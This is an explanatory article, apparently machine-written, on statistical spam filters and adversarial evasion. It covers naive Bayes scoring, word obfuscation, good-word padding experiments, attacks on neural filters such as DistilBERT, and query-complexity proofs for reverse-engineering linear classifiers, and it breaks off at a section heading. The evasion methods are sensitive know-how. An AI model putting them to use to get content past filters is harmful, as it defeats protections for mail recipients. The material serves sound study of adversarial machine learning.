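# Evading spam filters, and whether a filter that catches all spam is possible

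## How does a spam filter decide, and what can a sender do about it?

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming email and keeps unwanted bulk messages out of the recipient's inbox. Such messages date back to at least 1978, when a marketer at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation sent an advertisement to around 400 users of ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. Bulk advertising became a daily nuisance once the internet opened to commerce in the mid-1990s. Most modern filters learn from past mail which patterns go with unwanted messages. Senders respond by changing their messages until the patterns no longer match, which researchers call evasion.

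People who argue about whether spam filters can succeed often confuse three claims. The first is that a sender can get past a given filter, which anyone who has found spam in an inbox has seen happen. The second is that senders can evade every filter of a certain mathematical kind with little effort, which is a much stronger claim and requires a proof. The third is that nobody can build a filter that makes no mistakes, which could be false even if every filter now in use were easy to evade.

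### Spam, ham and the two errors

The Text Retrieval Conference, which ran public tests of spam filters, defined spam as unsolicited, unwanted email sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship to the recipient. Cormack (2006), in *Email Spam Filtering*, a survey of the field, dropped "unsolicited", since plenty of welcome mail is unsolicited too, and added that the sender means the message to arrive "notwithstanding measures to prevent its delivery". This makes the effort to defeat filters part of the definition. Cormack admitted that this is circular, because spam works if it evades filters and filters work if they recognize spam. Since spam must also be indiscriminate, a fraudulent letter written to one chosen victim does not count, but a mass mailing does, even if software has put each recipient's name in the greeting.

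Spam is unwanted bulk mail, and legitimate mail is called ham. A filter produces a false negative when it delivers spam and a false positive when it blocks ham. Most filters score each message and block it if the score exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham judged that, for most users, losing a legitimate message is ten times as bad as receiving a spam. A filter that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, but it also flagged 1.2% of the legitimate messages. At that rate, someone who receives a thousand legitimate messages a month would lose about twelve of them.

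A filter that blocks every message catches all spam, so catching all spam is not enough to make a filter useful. A perfect filter would have no false negatives and no false positives. But Cormack reported significant disagreement among people about whether perhaps as many as 3% of messages are spam, so a filter can only be perfect by a particular recipient's judgment.

### From blocklists to learned filters

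Early defences blocked mail based on where it came from. In the mid-1990s the engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began to keep a list of network addresses that had sent spam, so that mail servers could refuse messages from those addresses. Other filters checked the text against hand-written rules, such as blocking a message if the subject line is all capitals or if it opens with "Dear Friend". Graham spent about six months writing filters of this kind. The first rules caught a great deal of spam, but the last few percent was very hard to recognize, and each time he made the rules stricter, he got more false positives.

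The alternative was to have a program learn the rules from examples. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) objected that users had to keep retuning hand-written rules as spam changed. They also objected that the rules returned only a yes or no, with no degree of confidence, so they couldn't account for how much worse it is to lose legitimate mail than to let spam through. Their filter estimated the probability that a message was junk, and blocked it only if that probability exceeded 99.9%.

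Bayesian filtering took some years to catch on. When Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues tested it against keyword filtering in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, most filters still relied on keyword patterns. Graham's essay of August 2002 changed this by describing a filter simple enough for any programmer to copy. Graham trained it on about 4,000 spam and 4,000 other messages from his own mail, and wrote that it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 with no false positives. Within months of the essay, he could count more than 30 statistical filters, including Apple's and MSN's. He later told Haskins in an interview that Bayesian filtering was not new in 2002, but that the earlier filters had worked badly enough to put people off the idea.

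### How the evidence adds up

A learned filter classifies a message by its features, which are measurable properties, usually the presence or absence of each word. Sahami and colleagues represented each message as a list with one entry for each word in their collection, 1 if the message contained the word and 0 if it didn't. They discarded words that appeared fewer than three times and kept the 500 features most informative about whether a message was junk. Features can also be phrases or other clues. The group tried about 35 phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 other clues, including the hour a message arrived and whether its sender had a university address.

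To get from features to a verdict, most of the early filters used naive Bayes. Call the row of features x. Bayes' theorem says that

P(spam | x) = P(x | spam) · P(spam) / P(x)

and the same holds with "ham" in place of "spam". Dividing one equation by the other gets rid of P(x) and leaves the odds that the message is spam. The difficulty is P(x | spam), the chance that a spam message contains exactly this combination of words, because nearly every message is a combination that has never occurred before. Naive Bayes gets round this by assuming that, within spam and within ham, each word turns up independently of all the others. The chance of the combination is then the product of the chances for the separate words, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

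log [P(spam | x) / P(ham | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(ham)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | ham)]

Now let pᵢ be the share of spam messages that contain word i, and qᵢ the share of ham messages that do. If the word is present it adds log(pᵢ/qᵢ) to the sum, and if it is absent it adds log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)). Collecting the terms gives

score(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = log [pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / (qᵢ(1 − pᵢ))]

and b is a constant, the same for every message. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds log(t/(1 − t)), where t is the probability that the designer has chosen as the threshold.

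For the word "click", Graham's figures are p = 0.797 and q = 0.012. Using natural logarithms, the word's presence adds 4.2 to the score and its absence subtracts 1.6, so its weight is about 5.8. If spam and ham are equally common and there is no other evidence, a message containing "click" has odds of 66 to 1 of being spam, or a probability of 98.5%. Graham's filter would block this message because it blocked anything above 90% (a score of 2.2), but a filter with the 99.9% threshold of Sahami and colleagues (a score of 6.9) would not.

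A linear filter adds up one weight per feature and compares the total with a threshold. If each message is a point in a space with one dimension per word, a flat surface separates the blocked messages from the delivered ones. A word carries the same weight whatever else the message contains. This is convenient for the designer, but it also lets a sender keep an incriminating word and offset it with "good words", which are typical of ham.

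*Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* compares five versions of naive Bayes, and the derivation above is for the one in which a word is simply present or absent. Graham's filter differs from that version because it used only the fifteen words in a message whose spam probabilities were furthest from one half. Those fifteen contributions add up in the same way, but adding a strong word can displace a weaker one from the fifteen, so the filter is not strictly linear.

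The independence assumption is also false. "Free" and "money" often appear together, but naive Bayes counts them as two separate pieces of evidence, which makes it overconfident. Sahami and colleagues doubted that their filter's probabilities were very accurate, and their results support that doubt. They tested it on 251 messages that arrived after the training mail. Their percentages imply that 175 were junk and 76 were legitimate. The version that used words alone blocked 5 of the 76 legitimate messages, despite its 99.9% threshold. With the phrases and other clues added, the filter blocked no legitimate messages and missed only 3 junk messages, but zero errors in 76 legitimate messages is compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 4%.

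### Why accuracy on old mail is no guarantee

A deeper reason for caution about such tests is that learning from examples relies on what statisticians call a stationarity assumption: the mail a filter trains on and the mail it later judges come from the same distribution. If they do, the error rate on a large sample of old mail is a good estimate of the error rate on new mail. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) pointed out that an attacker with some control over either body of mail can easily break this assumption, and treated this as the central problem of the subject.

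A filter that misses one spam in 200, about the rate Graham reported, lets through half a percent of the mail from spammers who don't adapt to it. But a spammer who finds out what the missed messages look like can send only messages like those. The filter then misses all of that spammer's mail, although it is still as accurate as before on the kind of mail that trained it. Its error rate is an average over messages that nobody chose with this filter in mind, so it doesn't apply to a sender who chooses messages to get past it.

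Graham compared most earlier anti-spam techniques to pesticides that breed resistant bugs, and thought anyone proposing a filter should explain how it would fare against spammers who knew exactly how it worked. He answered that a learned filter can retrain, so a spammer who disguises a word by replacing "o" with a zero soon creates a token that is even stronger evidence of spam than the original. Spammers also still have to deliver their pitch. To beat the filter, they would have to make their mail indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, and Graham guessed that this would leave them with little more than "Thought you should check out the following" and a link.

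The retraining argument is weaker than it looks, because the filter can learn the new spelling only from examples, and the sender may have moved on by the time it has them. The argument about the pitch has held up better. Barreno and colleagues also noted that a disguised message may sell less, which limits how much disguise is worthwhile for a spammer. But how much evasion reduces sales depends on the filter and on what the sender can find out about it.

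### What a sender can do

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems along three axes, one of which is the attacker's influence over training. In an exploratory attack, the spammer leaves the filter unchanged and looks for spam that it will deliver, for instance by replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms. A causative attack changes what the filter learns. For example, a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same words, so a filter that records only which words are present cannot tell them apart. If it trains on the harmless version as ham, the advertisement will look like ham too.

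Attacks also differ in the kind of error the attacker wants. Attacks on integrity, such as ordinary spamming, aim for false negatives. Attacks on availability aim to stop legitimate mail from reaching its reader, usually through false positives. For example, a dishonest trader might want a competitor's orders to end up in the spam folder. A cruder attack on availability doesn't require tampering with the filter's training. A spammer can put the victim's address in the "From" line of a huge campaign, and the bounced messages, holiday replies and angry answers will bury the victim's real mail.

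The last axis is how specific the attacker's goal is. In a targeted attack, the spammer has one particular message to get through. In an indiscriminate attack, any of a large number of variants will do, which is easier, although trying too many variants may itself make the sender stand out. This axis is more of a sliding scale than the other two. Treating each axis as a choice between two options gives eight classes of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a later paper from Tygar's circle, added attacks on privacy, in which someone uses a filter's responses to extract confidential information about the mail used to train it.

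In these terms, evasion is an exploratory attack on integrity, and poisoning is the common name for causative attacks. Huang and colleagues observed that the attacks spammers were known to use against working filters were mostly exploratory attacks on integrity, which disguised the parts of a message that looked like spam or added material that did not. The order of moves gives the sender a large advantage. The designer picks a learning method, the method produces a filter, and the sender then decides what to send.

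How well a sender can exploit that last move depends on what he knows about the filter. Huang and colleagues distinguished between knowing the learning algorithm, the features and the training data. They advised designers to follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic hopes of secrecy. The algorithm is often public (anyone can read the source code of SpamBayes, a popular filter that the Berkeley group attacked in experiments), and features such as single words are easy to guess. Designers have the best chance of protecting the training data. An attacker who has all three can rebuild the filter exactly.

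A sender who knows the weights of a linear filter can compute the score of any draft without sending it, see how far it is above the threshold, and choose the least damaging changes that bring it below. A sender without the weights has to send test queries, which are messages meant only to discover whether the filter blocks them. Each query reveals whether the message was blocked or delivered, but not how close its score was to the threshold.

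A spammer may find it hard even to learn whether a filter let his message through. He can send test messages to his own account behind the same filter, and Cormack noted that a server's failure to reject a message may reveal something about the filter. But Graham wanted each user to have a separate filter, trained on that user's own mail, partly to make such tests less useful. The word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, was practically a password for reaching him, and a spammer could not have learned that from a test account.

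## Why do a few added or altered words get spam through?

A linear filter adds up the evidence from each word, so a spammer can lower a message's score by removing incriminating words or adding innocent ones. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, wrote that these are the only ways past a Bayesian filter and that spammers were already trying both. His own filter still caught over 99.7% of his spam a year after he described it. Researchers who attacked other filters over the next two years had much more success, mostly because they chose words more carefully.

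The number of words a spammer must add depends on which ones he chooses. Suppose a filter blocks every message that scores above 1, and his spam scores 6. If he guesses at good words and finds ones worth −0.5 each, he needs ten of them. If he has tested the filter and found words worth −2, he needs only three. He can also disguise a bad word. Suppose "mortgage" contributes 4 of the 6 points, and he respells it in a way that never occurred in the training mail. The new spelling has no weight yet, so the score falls to 2, and he needs only two of the guessed words. If the filter records only whether a word is present, the added words must all be different, because repeating one doesn't change the score.

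### Disguised words

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the naive Bayes filter POPFile, catalogued the tricks he found in spam in *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003). Some spammers swapped letters for digits, as in "V1DE0 T4PE M0RTG4GE", or put accents on English words. A person can read these easily, but a program that looks up exact strings finds none of the words it has weights for. Hand-written rules were also clumsy against these changes. Levine's *Machine Learning in Spam Filtering* showed a rule for "viagra" growing from six letters to a pattern of nearly fifty characters to allow for digits, symbols, dots and stray spaces.

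Other tricks target an earlier step, tokenization, in which the filter splits the text into words. "M O R T G A G E" comes out as eight single letters. Spammers also exploited HTML, the code behind web pages, which can contain things that never appear on the reader's screen. One spammer put an invisible comment in the middle of "millionaire", so that a filter reading the raw code would find only "milli" and "onaire". Another laid out a whole message as a table and filled it column by column. The lines looked normal on the screen, but the code contained only vertical slices of the text, one to three letters wide.

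Spammers can also put good words in an email's code without showing them on the screen. They have written the words in white on a white background, a trick still in use, or put an entire news report about weapons inspectors in Iraq inside a bogus HTML tag, which mail programs don't display.

The remedy is to score the text that the reader will see. POPFile rejoined spaced-out letters, removed comments and tracked font colours. According to *2003 MIT Spam Conference* (2003), a report in ;login:, the magazine of the computing association USENIX, a good filter has to work in "eye space" rather than "ASCII space", the literal bytes of the message. The report added that this might require building a full HTML and JavaScript engine into the filter. At the time, POPFile had no good solution for messages that a script assembled on the reader's computer.

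Disguising a word can also help a filter identify spam. Graham-Cumming's *Pseudo-words for spam detection in an unmodified Naive Bayesian Text Classifier* describes how POPFile turns a disguise into an extra feature and weights it like any word. Legitimate email rarely breaks up "Viagra" with invisible code, so such a feature is strong evidence of spam. Together with better parsing, these features raised POPFile's accuracy to over 99.8%.

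*Novelty, Trends and Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) analysed 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% contained some kind of trick, and 20% used simple respelling, but the share with no tricks was rising. Graham-Cumming thought that some senders had realized that tricks made their mail easier to spot. Visible good words don't have this drawback, since ordinary mail is full of them, but the sender has to find out which words they are.

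### Guesswork against feedback

In a 2004 talk at MIT, *How to Beat an Adaptive Spam Filter*, Graham-Cumming described two attacks on his own spam filter, POPFile. He first padded a very short spam with random words, and POPFile delivered only 0.04% of the padded messages. He then added a web bug to each message, an image stored on the sender's server. When someone opens the message, the mail program fetches the image, which tells the sender that the message arrived. He used these signals to train a second Bayesian filter, which Atwood calls the "evil" POPFile in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, on the padding that had got through. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, Graham-Cumming had a small set of words that would get a spam past POPFile.

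Sending ten thousand messages is a lot of effort for one inbox. The attack also fails if the mail program doesn't fetch images from strangers, and Atwood noted that Microsoft's Outlook Express had started to block them by default. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, an online discussion of the talk, reported an easier way to get some of the same information. He looked at the uncommon words found near his own email address on the web, and around 40% of them were "pure ham" to his filter. This worked less well than feedback, but he considered it practical. It also weakens Graham's case for personal filters, because "Lisp", the word that protected Graham's inbox, was in an essay he had published himself.

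Later that year, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried to improve the guesswork. They trained SpamBayes on 3,000 spam and 3,000 ham messages, and trained another free filter, CRM114, on whichever of those messages it got wrong. They then took a spam of a few lines, which advertised a spyware remover and which both filters caught, and added between 10 and 400 random words. In one series the words came from a dictionary. In the other they came from a list of common English words, from which Wittel and Wu had removed the spammy ones. They made 1,000 variants for each number of words. SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, ham and "unsure", and it gave these verdicts:

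| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / ham | Common words: spam / unsure / ham |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Training SpamBayes on the original, unpadded spam helped only a little. It then passed 735 variants padded with 100 common words as ham, down from 943, and still passed all the variants padded with 200.

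CRM114 caught every variant, and adding more common words raised the message's spam score, probably because CRM114 weighs sequences of words. Random padding contains plenty of common words but few common phrases, and Wittel and Wu suspected that some of the accidental sequences counted as signs of spam. Yerazunis, who created CRM114, also found in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (2004) that one method based on word sequences was considerably more accurate than ordinary Bayesian filtering. But a sender could get round this defence by copying whole sentences from ordinary text, which Wittel and Wu did not test.

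Wittel and Wu's experiment used a single spam message, and critics objected that it had almost no headers (the lines recording a message's sender and route), which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily. Dictionary words did eventually get past SpamBayes, which conflicts with Graham-Cumming's result. Wittel and Wu thought that differences in the training mail or the scoring method might explain the conflict. Still, the results show that the same padding can completely defeat one statistical filter and raise the spam score in another.

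### Half a million Hotmail messages

In 2005, Lowd and Meek reported a much larger experiment in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteers at Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, had labelled as spam or legitimate, then tested them on 10,000 later ones. One filter used naive Bayes, which works out each word's weight separately. The other used maximum entropy, better known today as logistic regression, which adjusts all the weights together so that their sum predicts the labels as well as possible. Both methods produce linear filters. Maximum entropy was more accurate here, missing 31% less spam when both filters were set to block 10% of legitimate mail.

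A false-positive rate of 10% would be too high in practice, though Lowd and Meek attributed part of it to users who had mislabelled messages. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to attack. A filter that blocks little legitimate mail has to set a high threshold for spam, so the sender doesn't have to lower a message's spam score as much to get it through.

To compare the filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. The strongest good word had a weight of −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter. So even a sender who knew every weight would need to add at least eight words to get that half past naive Bayes, but might need only two for maximum entropy.

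Lowd and Meek first tried three ways of choosing words without any feedback:

- Random dictionary words backfired, because the average dictionary word counted as evidence of spam. Following Graham-Cumming, they explained that most email was by then spam and that much of it already contained random words.
- The most frequent words in collections of news, general English and online discussion did help, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them to get the median spam through.
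- Words that were much more frequent in those collections than in a public archive of spam did far better. It took 112 such words from Reuters news articles to beat naive Bayes, and 149 from discussions on USENET, an early network of online forums, to beat maximum entropy.

The last result is the basis for Lowd and Meek's headline claim that a sender without feedback can get half of blocked spam past either filter with 150 words or fewer. That slightly overstates what the sender can do, because he needs a different list for each filter and can't tell which to use without feedback. The Reuters list took 735 words against maximum entropy, and the USENET list took 257 against naive Bayes. The best single choice for both filters was a list drawn from transcribed speech, which took up to 256 words.

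Truly random words failed against POPFile, CRM114 and both Hotmail filters. They worked against SpamBayes, but the sender had to add hundreds of them. These results qualify a common criticism, noted in Graham-Cumming's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), that statistical filters are easy to fool with random words. The trick is usually called "Bayesian poisoning", which is misleading when the sender only wants to get one message past a trained filter, because this doesn't change the filter's training.

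With test queries, the attack needed far fewer added words. Lowd and Meek started with one message that the filter delivered and one that it blocked, and changed the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocked it. This gave them a message that was only just spam. They then added dictionary words to it, one per query. If the filter delivered the message, the added word was a good one. A quick version of the attack stopped once it had found enough good words. A slower version looked for the strongest ones by testing them against bad words of different weights. The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test queries in brackets.

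| How the sender chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best list for that filter | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Lowd and Meek thought even 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, so over 60,000 could be practical at that scale. If the filter protected only 1,000 accounts, 10,000 queries might be too many.

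Maximum entropy was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail but easier to beat for a sender who could test the filter. Its most useful words had very large weights, so a sender who found them needed only a few. Lowd and Meek retrained it with a setting that kept the weights smaller. The attacks then took 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. They expected shrinking the weights further to make it more robust but less accurate when nobody was attacking it.

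### Retraining

Lowd and Meek also considered defenses. They thought that looking for lists of unrelated words wouldn't work for long, because a sender could find web paragraphs rich in good words or generate some with a language model. If the filter gave deliberately unreliable answers to test queries, they expected the sender would just repeat the queries. Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective.

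Researchers tested the attack by adding good words to each spam one at a time, from a list of 1,000, until the filter delivered it. If 100 words weren't enough, they sent the original. The quickly found words reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and 99.8% for maximum entropy. The strongest words reduced it by 87% and 99.9%. The researchers then retrained the filters on 5,000 further messages, in which the spam was padded in the same way, and gave these messages extra weight. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack, whether or not the spam contained good words.

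The recovery was large, but the test favoured the filter. The padding came from the same lists before and after retraining, so the retrained filters were never tested against a sender who had looked for new words. Lowd and Meek also chose the extra weight that gave the best results on their test data. They wrote that they assumed "(and hope!)" that filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new words, but their experiment doesn't show whether this is true. It also doesn't support their remark that "no spam filter is safe", because they attacked only two filters, both linear.

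The older methods are still worth using partly because they are easy to retrain. In *Enhancing email spam detection with LLMs* (FOSDEM, 2025), a talk about the open-source filter Rspamd, the speaker still liked Bayesian filtering because it adapts easily to new content.

### Do neural filters resist?

In 2004 and 2005, when the experiments were done, filters mostly counted words. A neural network can respond to words in combination, so a good word doesn't have to lower the spam score by the same amount in every message, and the arithmetic of the worked example no longer applies. This might stop simple word tricks from working.

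In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) tested six neural filters on three public collections of email. Their most detailed results are for a collection of about 17,000 spam messages and 16,500 legitimate ones, the latter from employees of the energy company Enron. They trained the filters on 80% of this collection and tested them on the rest. Two of the filters were LSTMs, which process a text in order, and one of these had an added "attention" layer that gives more influence to the most relevant words. The others were a plain dense network, a convolutional network (which picks up short local patterns), a small transformer, and DistilBERT, a compact language model already trained on general text.

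Hotoğlu and colleagues chose which words to change by giving the plain LSTM filter each word on its own and recording how spammy it rated them. They then altered the spammiest words in spam and the least spammy words in ham, changing 3% of the words in the collection. In one attack they replaced each chosen word with a marker for an unknown word, which has the same effect as a spelling the filter can't recognize. In another they inserted random letters, and in a third they substituted synonyms. The figures are the percentages of test messages each filter classified correctly.

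| Filter | No attack | Unknown words | Inserted letters | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6 | 55.4 | 64.4 | 96.3 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 76.3 | 79.9 | 97.4 |
| Dense | 98.4 | 81.1 | 79.4 | 96.8 |
| Convolutional | 98.9 | 88.8 | 77.1 | 97.1 |
| Transformer | 97.2 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 96.6 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 55.4 | 63.7 | 93.8 |

About half of the test messages were spam, so 55% is little better than guessing. Hotoğlu and colleagues also altered legitimate mail, which a real spammer can't edit, so these numbers are not evasion rates. The inserted letters would also lose the sender readers, because at the strength used here "localhost" becomes something like "loscahblhost". Synonyms keep a message readable. They did little damage, but this attack changed less of the text because many of the chosen words had no synonym.

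Adding a ham sentence to each spam, while leaving ham unchanged, is the closest of their attacks to the old good word attack. Five of the six filters still classified between 91% and 98% of the messages correctly. DistilBERT's accuracy fell by about five percentage points, so roughly another tenth of the spam got through. The published figure for the convolutional filter is only 59%, but the text describes all six filters as highly resilient to this attack, and the 59% looks as if it belongs to the opposite attack, in which they added spam sentences to ham. Neural filters therefore resisted crude padding fairly well, but adding one sentence is a much milder test than adding dozens of hand-picked words, as Lowd and Meek did.

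Hotoğlu and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, write 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages. DistilBERT classified 71% of them correctly, and the other five filters between 32% and 46%. Because these scores include the legitimate messages, they may reflect how badly filters trained on old Enron mail handle a new style of writing more than how much spam would get through.

As in the older experiments, the choice of words mattered a great deal. When the researchers picked words by the influence an attention layer gave them, instead of by the LSTM's spam ratings, the unknown-word attack left all six filters between 84% and 92% accurate. The LSTM's ratings also worked against filters not used to produce them, and DistilBERT did as badly as the LSTM itself. A spammer might therefore be able to choose words using his own filter, without sending the target any test queries.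 But the LSTM had learned from the same mail as the other filters, and a real spammer would seldom have the mail his target was trained on.

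## How many test messages does it take to beat a linear filter?

The good word experiments measured how many test queries it took to beat two particular filters. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) proved that a sender can beat any linear filter with a limited number of queries. They also proved how close his disguise comes to the one that changes the message least, which he could have found if he knew every weight. If features can vary continuously, he can get as close to that minimum as he likes. If each word is either present or absent, and every change counts equally, he needs at most twice as many changes as the minimum.

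### The sender's problem

Lowd and Meek called the problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. The sender starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. He doesn't know the filter's weights, but he knows which features it uses and can test any combination of them. Dalvi and colleagues had earlier assumed that the sender knows the whole filter, which Lowd and Meek thought unrealistic.

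The sender also has an ideal message, the one that would sell best if it arrived, and every departure from it costs him something. Lowd and Meek added up the departures:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

In this formula, xᵃ is the sender's ideal message, x is the message he actually sends, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name would hurt sales more than removing most other words, so its aᵢ would be higher. In the simplest version, every aᵢ is 1, and the total cost is the number of words the sender has added, removed or disguised.

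The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the lowest cost of any message that the filter delivers. A class of filters is "ACRE k-learnable" if an algorithm can use polynomially many queries to find, for every filter in the class, a delivered message that costs at most k times the MAC. "Polynomially many" means that the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the space needed to write down the filter and the two starting messages. If k is 2 and the best disguise changes 10 words, the algorithm will find one that changes at most 20.

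Some filters are very easy to search. Suppose a filter blocks only messages that contain every word on a secret list. The sender takes a blocked message and tests it with each word removed in turn. If the filter delivers the shortened message, the removed word is on the list. For a message of n words, he learns the whole list in at most n queries, and then he only has to drop the listed word he needs least. At the other extreme, if a filter delivers just two messages, a sender who has one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying an enormous number of combinations.

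### Features that can take any value

For linear filters, Lowd and Meek began with features that can vary continuously. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Much as in the good word attack, the sender changes the blocked message into the delivered one, a feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The feature he changed last must have a weight other than zero. This takes at most n queries.
2. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no verdicts, so he can call the weight of this feature 1 (or −1, if increasing the feature lowers the score). He adjusts the feature by binary search, halving the range each time, until he has a message just below the threshold. Then he moves the feature by one more unit, so that the message scores almost exactly 1 below the threshold.
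3. From there he changes one other feature by larger and larger amounts until the filter blocks the message, and narrows down the point at which the verdict flips. If that takes a change of 4 units, then 4 units add 1 to the score and the weight is 1/4. He does this for every feature, and if even a very large change in either direction makes no difference, he treats the weight as zero.
4. He divides the size of each weight by the price of changing that feature and picks the feature with the highest ratio. He then goes back to his ideal message and changes only that feature until the filter delivers it.

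It may seem surprising that changing one feature is enough. Suppose the ideal message scores 6 above the threshold. Changing feature A by one unit lowers the score by 2 and costs 1, while changing feature B by one unit lowers it by 3 and costs 2. Each unit of cost then buys 2 points through A but only 1.5 through B. Using A alone gets the message through at a cost of 3, using B alone costs 4, and getting half of the reduction from each costs 3.5. More generally, if the ideal message scores g above the threshold, a sender who spends C can lower the score by at most C times the best ratio. The cheapest way through is to spend everything on the best feature:

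MAC = g / max(|wᵢ|/aᵢ)

The sender has measured the weights only approximately, so he may pick a feature slightly worse than the best. He can make the loss as small as he likes by measuring more precisely. Linear filters with continuous features are therefore ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable for any ε above zero. The proof assumes that he can change a feature as far as he needs to, which is often impossible in email. For example, the share of capital letters in a message can't exceed 100%.

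Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, put the number of queries on the order of n × L, where L is the number of steps in a binary search for the MAC. L grows very slowly as the search gets more precise. If the sender initially knows the MAC only to within a factor of 1,000, it takes seven steps to get within 10% of it and ten to get within 1%.

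A sender who wants to learn all the weights can't do much better than this. *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions* (Krivcenko, Nguyen and de Wolf, 2026) restates the known lower bound, on the order of n·log(1/ε) queries for an error of ε. Each query has two possible answers, so it provides one bit of information, while the number of distinguishable sets of weights grows exponentially with n. But the sender doesn't need all the weights. Nelson and colleagues searched directly for the smallest single change that gets the message through, which reduced the number of queries to the order of n × √L.

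Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, also derived a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs to do about as well as one with full knowledge of the classifier. The bound depends on the entropy of the classifier's decision boundaries, which is roughly how uncertain the attacker is about where the line between the two verdicts is.

### Words that are either present or absent

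Many spam filters record only whether a word is present. The sender gains nothing by repeating his best word, so he usually has to change several words. Measuring the weights also becomes much harder, because he can no longer adjust a feature until the score is exactly at the threshold.

To see the effect of a word, a spammer needs two messages that differ only in that word, one blocked and one delivered. If no such pair exists, the word never affects the filter's decision. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether such a pair exists is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method for solving these problems that is fast in every case.

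Their proof turns another NP-complete problem, subset sum, into a spam filter. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. Each number becomes the weight of one word, the target becomes the threshold, and one extra word gets a weight of ½. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a threshold of 11, a message containing the words worth 3 and 8 scores exactly 11, so the filter delivers it. Adding the extra word raises the score to 11.5, and the filter blocks it. If the threshold is 10 instead, every message without the extra word scores either 8 or less or 11 or more, so adding the extra word never changes the verdict. Even a sender who knows all the weights has to solve the subset sum problem to find out whether the extra word matters.

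But a word that matters only in such finely balanced messages is of little use to a spammer. Lowd and Meek's second algorithm therefore doesn't try to learn the weights. It starts from the delivered message, lists every word in which this differs from the ideal spam, and shortens the list in two ways:

- It undoes one of the changes. If the filter still delivers the message, the change was unnecessary and stays undone.
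- It undoes two changes and makes one new change in their place. If the filter still delivers the message, the swap stays.

Each successful step lowers the cost by 1. The algorithm stops when no further step succeeds, and the cost of its final message is at most twice the MAC.

To see why, suppose the ideal message scores 6 above the threshold and the smallest disguise changes two words. Together they lower the score by at least 6, so the better change lowers it by at least 3. Now suppose the algorithm has stopped at a message with five changes, all different from those two. Undoing any one of the five would get the message caught, so any four of them must lower the score by less than 6 in total. If those four are split into two pairs, at least one pair lowers the score by less than 3. The algorithm could have replaced that pair with the better change from the smallest disguise and still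 passed the filter, so it should not have stopped.

The same argument works for any numbers. If the disguise with the fewest changes has m of them, its best change lowers the score by at least g/m. A message with more than 2m changes, none of which the algorithm can undo, must contain a pair that lowers the score by less than g/m. If the two messages share some changes, the argument is applied to the rest.

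The guarantee holds only if every change is equally undesirable to the sender, because the proof is based only on the number of changes. This is a serious limitation for a real advertisement. Removing the product's name would count as better than making two harmless additions, though the sender would almost certainly prefer the additions.

A polynomial number of queries can also be far too many in practice. If 200 changes are left after the first step, there are 19,900 possible pairs. Trying each pair against about 23,000 possible replacements would take more than 450 million queries. In their experiment, Lowd and Meek used far fewer queries without losing the guarantee. They never repeated a test that could not help, and they grouped the changes into pairs so they only had to test about as many pairs as there were changes. This works because at least one pair in any such grouping must be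 average or worse.

### The search in practice

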